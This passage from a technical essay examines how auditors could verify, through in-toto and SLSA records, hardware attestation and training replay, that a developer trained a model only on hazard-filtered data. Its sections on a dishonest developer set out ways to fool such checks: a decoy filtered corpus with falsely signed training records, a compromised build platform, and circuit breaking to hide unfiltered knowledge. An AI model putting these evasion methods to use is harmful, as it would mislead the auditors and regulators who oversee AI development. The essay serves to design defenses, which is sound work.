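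A 19 percent slowdown would also add about $19 million to a $100 million run, if cost rose in proportion to time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that developers would accept only a single-digit percentage overhead. The gap may narrow in large runs, because processors in those runs often spend much of their time waiting to exchange data, and the Training Witnesses system did best under those conditions.

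Exact replay may be a bigger obstacle. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight processors, making the calculation deterministic added 1.6 to 8.2 percent to training time. Large runs often split individual matrices across processors, and the standard deterministic settings for combining the pieces reduce the bandwidth between processors by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this loss and estimate a total overhead of 2 to 10 percent for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. They list 13 open problems and expect a usable proof of concept to take about three years. Their first design excludes mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and are now a common choice for developers' largest systems.

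## Which faults would a complete chain of records catch?

Each record described so far covers part of the route from a filter's source code to a trained model, and a developer could join them into one chain. Suppose a company cleans a web corpus with the two-stage filter from the *Deep Ignorance* study, which uses a list of 6,178 terms and a classifier, and then trains a model on the result in a single stage. An in-toto layout for this pipeline might have six steps.

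| Step | Signer | Rules for materials | Rules for products |
|---|---|---|---|
| snapshot | Storage system | none | CREATE raw |
| review | Two reviewers | none | CREATE source; CREATE config/*; CREATE job |
| build | Build platform | MATCH source WITH PRODUCTS FROM review | CREATE image |
| filter | Data cluster | MATCH image WITH PRODUCTS FROM build; MATCH config/* WITH PRODUCTS FROM review; MATCH raw WITH PRODUCTS FROM snapshot | CREATE filtered |
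| tokenize | Data cluster | MATCH image WITH PRODUCTS FROM build; MATCH filtered WITH PRODUCTS FROM filter | CREATE tokens |
| train | Training cluster | MATCH job WITH PRODUCTS FROM review; MATCH tokens WITH PRODUCTS FROM tokenize | CREATE weights |

The table omits two kinds of rule to save space. Each materials list begins with a REQUIRE rule for every file the step needs, and every list ends with DISALLOW *. The REQUIRE rules matter most in the filter step, where a run that never loaded the word list would otherwise pass.

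"Source" is the revision of the code that the reviewers approved. The "config" folder holds the word list, the classifier's weights and a settings file with the threshold. "Job" is a file that lists the data sources, their shares of the mixture and the shuffle seed. "Image" is a container image with the filter and the tokenizer. "Raw", "filtered" and "tokens" are manifests. Any step that reads shards has to check them against the manifest, as the stricter data loader does. Otherwise the rules could compare two identical manifests while the shards in storage differed from what the manifests list.

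A complete run might leave these records, with invented digests.

| Step | Materials | Products |
|---|---|---|
| snapshot | none | raw 5c1d… |
| review | none | source b41c…, config/terms 2e07…, config/classifier f5a9…, config/settings 61d8…, job 9a3b… |
| build | source b41c… | image c90a… |
| filter | image c90a…, config/terms 2e07…, config/classifier f5a9…, config/settings 61d8…, raw 5c1d… | filtered 48be… |
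| tokenize | image c90a…, filtered 48be… | tokens a3f2… |
| train | job 9a3b…, tokens a3f2… | weights e77b… |

A real layout would also trace the training program, which needs its own review and build, and should give each signer a separate key. In a sample layout by Clausner (2024), the owner's key also signs the build record, so anyone who stole it could change the layout and forge the record.

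The company would probably want to use SLSA's formats for some of these records, such as provenance for the build and a verification summary for the review. A sample summary in a post from SLSA (2025) lists a revision of Sigstore's JavaScript library, two branches that contain it, and Source Level 3. The company would need Level 4 to show that two people had approved the code.

Software that checks a layout against a mixture of formats is immature. in-toto's *attestation-verifier* can do this for a small example, but its documentation warns against using it in production. Melara (2025), one of the designers of Atlas, proposed simplifying the rules for such layouts. Each step would accept one kind of attestation, and the layout would specify which fields hold the materials and products, because the formats use different names for them. Plain links are the safer choice for now. Another option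 is AMPEL, a program that checks attestations against a policy. A guest post for SLSA (2025) describes using it to check a software release from end to end, with a signed summary at each step.

### The auditor's checks, in order

The auditor starts with the layout. To check its signature she needs the owner's public key, which she should get from somewhere other than the company's bundle of records. She also checks the expiry date, but an outdated layout may not have expired yet. The in-toto specification (2023) doesn't by itself protect against someone presenting such a layout, and recommends a separate system for distributing layouts securely. She could also compare the layout's digest with an entry in a transparency log.

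The reviewer then has to read the layout, because in-toto would accept one that left out a necessary step. She checks that it includes a filter step, that each list of rules ends with `DISALLOW *`, and that the signers don't all share one key.

Next she needs the links, seven of them because both reviewers sign. Her computer checks the signatures against the keys in the layout and confirms that the two reviewers reported the same digests. For the build, she must also decide how far to trust the platform. The links are small files of names, digests and commands, so the company can hand them over without revealing much.

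Her computer can now apply the rules without any more files. The image in the filter and tokenizing links is the one the build produced (c90a…). The filter used the three reviewed config files, the tokenizer read the filter's output (48be…), and the training job read the tokenizer's output (a3f2…). The company can run the same comparison before training begins, and would then find a stale corpus before spending anything on training. The specification allows checking part of a layout before a step, but leaves the details to whoever does it.

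At this point the records agree with one another, but the auditor hasn't seen any of the files they describe. The company has to show her the source, the config files and the job file, perhaps at its own offices. She hashes each one and compares the hash with the one recorded in the review's products. Then she reads the files to check that the threshold is 0.0105 and that the job file names only one data source. She can't learn much from reading the classifier's weights, so she tests the classifier on labelled documents. She also rebuilds the image from the source and checks that its hash is c90a…, which works only if the build is reproducible.

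The filter's link can include the program's printed output, so the company could have the filter print how many documents it removed. In the *Deep Ignorance* study, the filter removed about 4.4 million documents from the later, more specialised data at a threshold of 0.0105, and about 1.8 million at 0.5. If the settings file contained 0.0105 but the count were near 1.8 million, she would want an explanation.

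To check the shards, she needs the three manifests and a sample of raw, filtered and tokenized files. She hashes the sampled files and compares the hashes with the manifests. Tokenizing the filtered text again should exactly reproduce the company's tokenized shards. If she reruns the filter on the raw shards, she has to allow for documents whose scores are very close to the threshold.

Finally, she hashes the model's weights and compares the result with e77b…. Anyone can do this for a model with public weights. If users can reach the model only through an online interface, the company has to give her access to the weights and some evidence that the service runs them. A match shows that these are the weights listed in the training record, but not that the filtered tokens produced them. To establish that, she would need to repeat some of the training updates or have a record from a system that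 repeated some of them, such as Training Witnesses.

### Eight faults

The table assumes that the company wants the chain to work and that its signers report what they see.

| Fault | What catches it | What could still get past |
|---|---|---|
| Altered threshold | MATCH on the settings file | A threshold typed into the command, unless someone compares the recorded command with the expected one |
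| Replaced word list | MATCH on the word list | A bad list that both reviewers approved |
| Stale shards from an earlier run | MATCH on the filtered manifest, or the hash check on each shard | Stale shards copied in before the filter step wrote its manifest |
| Output shard changed after filtering | Hash check when the tokenizer reads it | A change made after the hash check and before the tokenizer reads the file |
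| Unfiltered source added to the mixture | MATCH on the job file, or DISALLOW * in the training step | A source that the training record omits |
| Compromised build platform | Not caught by the rules; an independent rebuild gives a different image | A compromised compiler that the rebuilder also uses |
| Filter faithfully run but ineffective | Not caught | Everything; only tests of the filter or the model help |
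| Data added in a later training stage | Digest of the released weights | Any later stage, if the auditor can't get the weights |

Suppose last month's run used a threshold of 0.5 and produced a manifest with the digest 1d94…, and an engineer tokenizes that run's output by mistake. The MATCH rule fails because the tokenizing link lists 1d94… and the filter's link lists 48be…. If the engineer submits last month's filter link so that the digests match, verification still fails, because that link lists last month's settings file and the reviewers approved a different one.

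A complete chain of records would not catch a compromised build platform, because the layout authorises that platform. An intruder who controls it can add code to the image that stops the filter from removing any document containing a chosen phrase. The platform then signs the infected image, say 83e6…, and the later steps all cite that digest. Similarly, the malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance. The company can defend against this by raising the build step's threshold to two and having a second organisation build the image as well. It can't easily do the same for the filter step, because two uncompromised runs of the classifier may give slightly different shards.

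No rule can detect a poor filter. If reviewers had approved a threshold of 0.5, the study's extra-weak model would have had a perfect chain of records, although it kept more of the unwanted knowledge than the other filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105 because it removed about 5 percent of the specialised data, and they deliberately did little further tuning. An auditor could see from the chain that the company used this threshold, but she would have to judge whether it was good.

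The last row matters because developers rarely train in a single stage. The study's unfiltered model scored 37.2 percent after its main stage and 39.7 percent after a second stage on 50 billion more tokens, according to EleutherAI. Scientific papers made up nearly a quarter of the second mix. The researchers didn't train a model with a filtered first stage and an unfiltered second one, so it's unclear how much knowledge the second stage would restore. If the company released the weights from the second stage, their digest would not be e77b…, and the auditor would know that the weights had changed after the recorded job. The fix is a longer layout, with filter, tokenize and train steps for each stage and a MATCH rule that makes the second job start from the first job's weights.

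### When the developer signs everything

A complete chain of records might not catch a dishonest company, because the company owns the repository, employs both reviewers, runs every cluster and holds every key. SLSA does not cover malicious producers, and in-toto's specification assumes that neither the owner nor the people who carry out the steps are malicious. If the company also runs the log, it can rewrite old entries or show the auditor one version and the public another.

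Cheating would not take much work. The company runs the published filter on the raw corpus, tokenizes the output and keeps all the shards for the auditor. Then it trains on unfiltered text and signs a training record that lists the filtered tokens, a3f2…, as the material and the real digest of the resulting weights as the product. Every signature is valid and every rule passes. If the auditor reruns the filter on any shard, her result matches, because the company did run the filter. By O'Brien and colleagues' figures, running both stages of the filter takes about a quarter of 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model.

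The signatures show only that the company's keys signed these statements. A signed letter from its chief executive would be about equally good evidence that the model never read the removed documents. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe the same problem with the documentation that AI laws require, since a provider could present a false or partial training set undetected. They add that even well-meaning developers have reasons to omit details, because competition is intense and a working model often depends on unplanned changes.

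Self-signed records have some value because they are specific and in-toto ties each one to a signer. If a former employee produced a loader log that contradicted the training record, the company couldn't blame the difference on loose wording, as it could with a blog post. This deters a company with a lot to lose in court from falsifying its records, but only if it thinks somebody might find out.

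The easiest improvement is for the auditor to write and sign the layout herself. In-toto trusts the layout's owner, so the owner should be the party who relies on the result. The company could then no longer leave out an inconvenient step, though it could still sign false links for the steps she chose.

### An outside platform

The decoy would not work if an outside company ran the training cluster, hashed the shards that the job reads and signed the link with its own key. The link would then list the digest of the unfiltered shards, and the MATCH rule on the tokens would fail. To cheat, the developer would have to corrupt or deceive that company. SLSA describes a similar effect in its account of the TanStack attack, where it writes that "the trust root moves rather than disappears" when developers use a shared build workflow instead of their own.

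The outsider who holds the signing key also has to observe the run, preferably without relying on the software that performs it. Someone who only signs the digests the developer sends can't vouch for the job. in-toto recommends separating the program that writes the records from the one that does the work. In the Atlas prototype, Spoczynski and colleagues put the recording program in its own container next to the training job.

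If an outside operator ran only the filter, the developer could still use the decoy, since it would have run that step honestly anyway. The auditor most needs an independent signer for the training step, but developers may be more willing to hand over a short filtering job than a training run that takes months on thousands of processors.

An operator can vouch only for jobs on its own machines. The developer could train a properly filtered model there and release a different one trained elsewhere. Hashing the released weights would expose this, unless the model is available only through an online interface and the auditor can't access the weights.

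Hardware can do part of the operator's job. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, and Millet, of Mithril Security, describe AICert, which uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. The chip records which software the machine started with and ties the training code and data to the final weights. An auditor with access to the data can hash it and compare the result with the certificate. In 2024 the prototype worked only for fine-tuning on public data on machines rented from Microsoft's cloud, and no third party had audited it.

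### Rebuilding a sample

Suppose the filter writes one filtered shard for each of 1,100 raw shards, and 40 of its jobs fail. An engineer copies the 40 raw shards into the output before the filter step writes its manifest. Every later digest will match, because the manifest already includes the unfiltered shards. An auditor who picks 55 raw shards at random and reruns the filter on them has about an 88 percent chance of picking at least one of the 40. If only one shard were wrong, her chance would be 5 percent.

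Running the whole filter took about 2,880 processor-hours in the *Deep Ignorance* study, so rerunning a twentieth of it would take about 144. She has to choose the shards after the company has committed to the manifest, because if the company knew her choice in advance, it could filter only those 55 shards.

Rebuilding a sample is therefore good at finding a filter that failed, or one that never ran on much of the corpus. It can't detect the decoy, because the decoy consists of correctly filtered shards. To detect it, the auditor has to repeat a sample of the training updates and check whether the company's shards produce its weights.

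### Publishing digests before training

If the company puts the digests of the layout, the config files and the manifests into a public log before the first training update, it can't change its account to fit later events. Suppose the company filtered its data at a threshold of 0.5, and a year later a researcher finds that the model gives detailed information about a particular toxin. Without the log entry, the company could rerun the filter at 0.0105 and sign a new chain with last year's date.

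A company that intended to cheat from the start would publish the decoy's digests. It might also publish entries for several corpora and later cite whichever suited it. Each entry should therefore name the training run it belongs to, and an auditor should be suspicious of a second entry for the same run.

Early digests are most useful when an auditor can also rerun training updates. In the protocol by Choi and colleagues, the digests also help fix the order of the batches. An auditor who knows the committed digests can pick updates at random, check that each batch belongs to the corpus and repeat the calculation. The decoy would fail because its batches wouldn't lead to the recorded weights. But the auditor needs the shards and the saved model states, and the company must be able to repeat its own training exactly.

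### Testing the model itself

An auditor with the weights can also collect evidence that doesn't depend on the company's records. If a supposedly filtered model did as well on the weapons-related test as the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, the company would need to explain the result.

A low score is harder to interpret. The study also included an unfiltered model that went through circuit breaking, a later round of training that disrupts how a model processes dangerous text internally. EleutherAI lists its score as 29.3 percent, slightly lower than the strongly filtered model's. A company could use the same treatment to hide that it had never filtered its data. The auditor could probably tell the difference by training the model further on the missing subject, because a filtered model takes much longer to learn it. But she would need a good collection of text on that subject, and for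 real weapons knowledge she might not be allowed to have one.

### Cost and confidentiality

Most of the chain would cost little to run, since the records are small and hashing takes little time next to training. Even rerunning the entire *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost only $8,640 at an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, compared with the $476,000 computing contract that covered all of the study's pretraining runs. Staff time would probably cost more, and developers may object that the extra steps would slow them down. A second person has to approve every change, engineers have to make the image reproducible, and nobody can fix a word list directly on the cluster any more. In return, the company could learn that the corpus is stale before a long training run, which is much cheaper than finding out afterwards.

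The objection is strongest for evidence about training, because the recording in Training Witnesses slowed training by up to 19 percent. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest that organisations check everything at critical stages and do lighter checks in between. For a hazard filter, the critical points are probably the end of filtering and the start of each training stage, when someone could swap one corpus for another. That schedule suits a company guarding against its own mistakes, but an auditor who suspects the company would still want evidence from the middle of the run.

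The confidentiality objection is stronger. The chain refers to the raw snapshot, which companies already have reasons to keep private, and to the word list and classifier, which people could use to write dangerous text that the filter misses.

The auditor can check the layout, the signatures and the rules without seeing these files, and the links can use file names that reveal little, such as "raw" and "tokens". For the remaining checks, Balan and colleagues recommend cryptographic commitments, which the company can publish without revealing the files and later open for a regulator. The settings file would need a salt, because an outsider who knew its format could otherwise try every plausible threshold until the digest matched 61d8….

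Raw shards can stay where they are if the auditor brings her program to the data. The company could run the program on machines she has inspected, or in a trusted execution environment, and let her take away only the list of shards that failed. The public would then receive a signed summary of the result and would have to trust the auditor.

Lawsuits are a harder problem, because a signed and dated manifest of the raw corpus would help anyone who claimed that the company had copied their work. Commitments would hide the manifest from the public, but probably not from a court. If the company already keeps the corpus, a court could demand that too, so the manifest might add little to its legal risk. The risk would grow more for a company that normally deletes its raw data after training, because it would have to keep the documents so that an auditor could rerun its filters.
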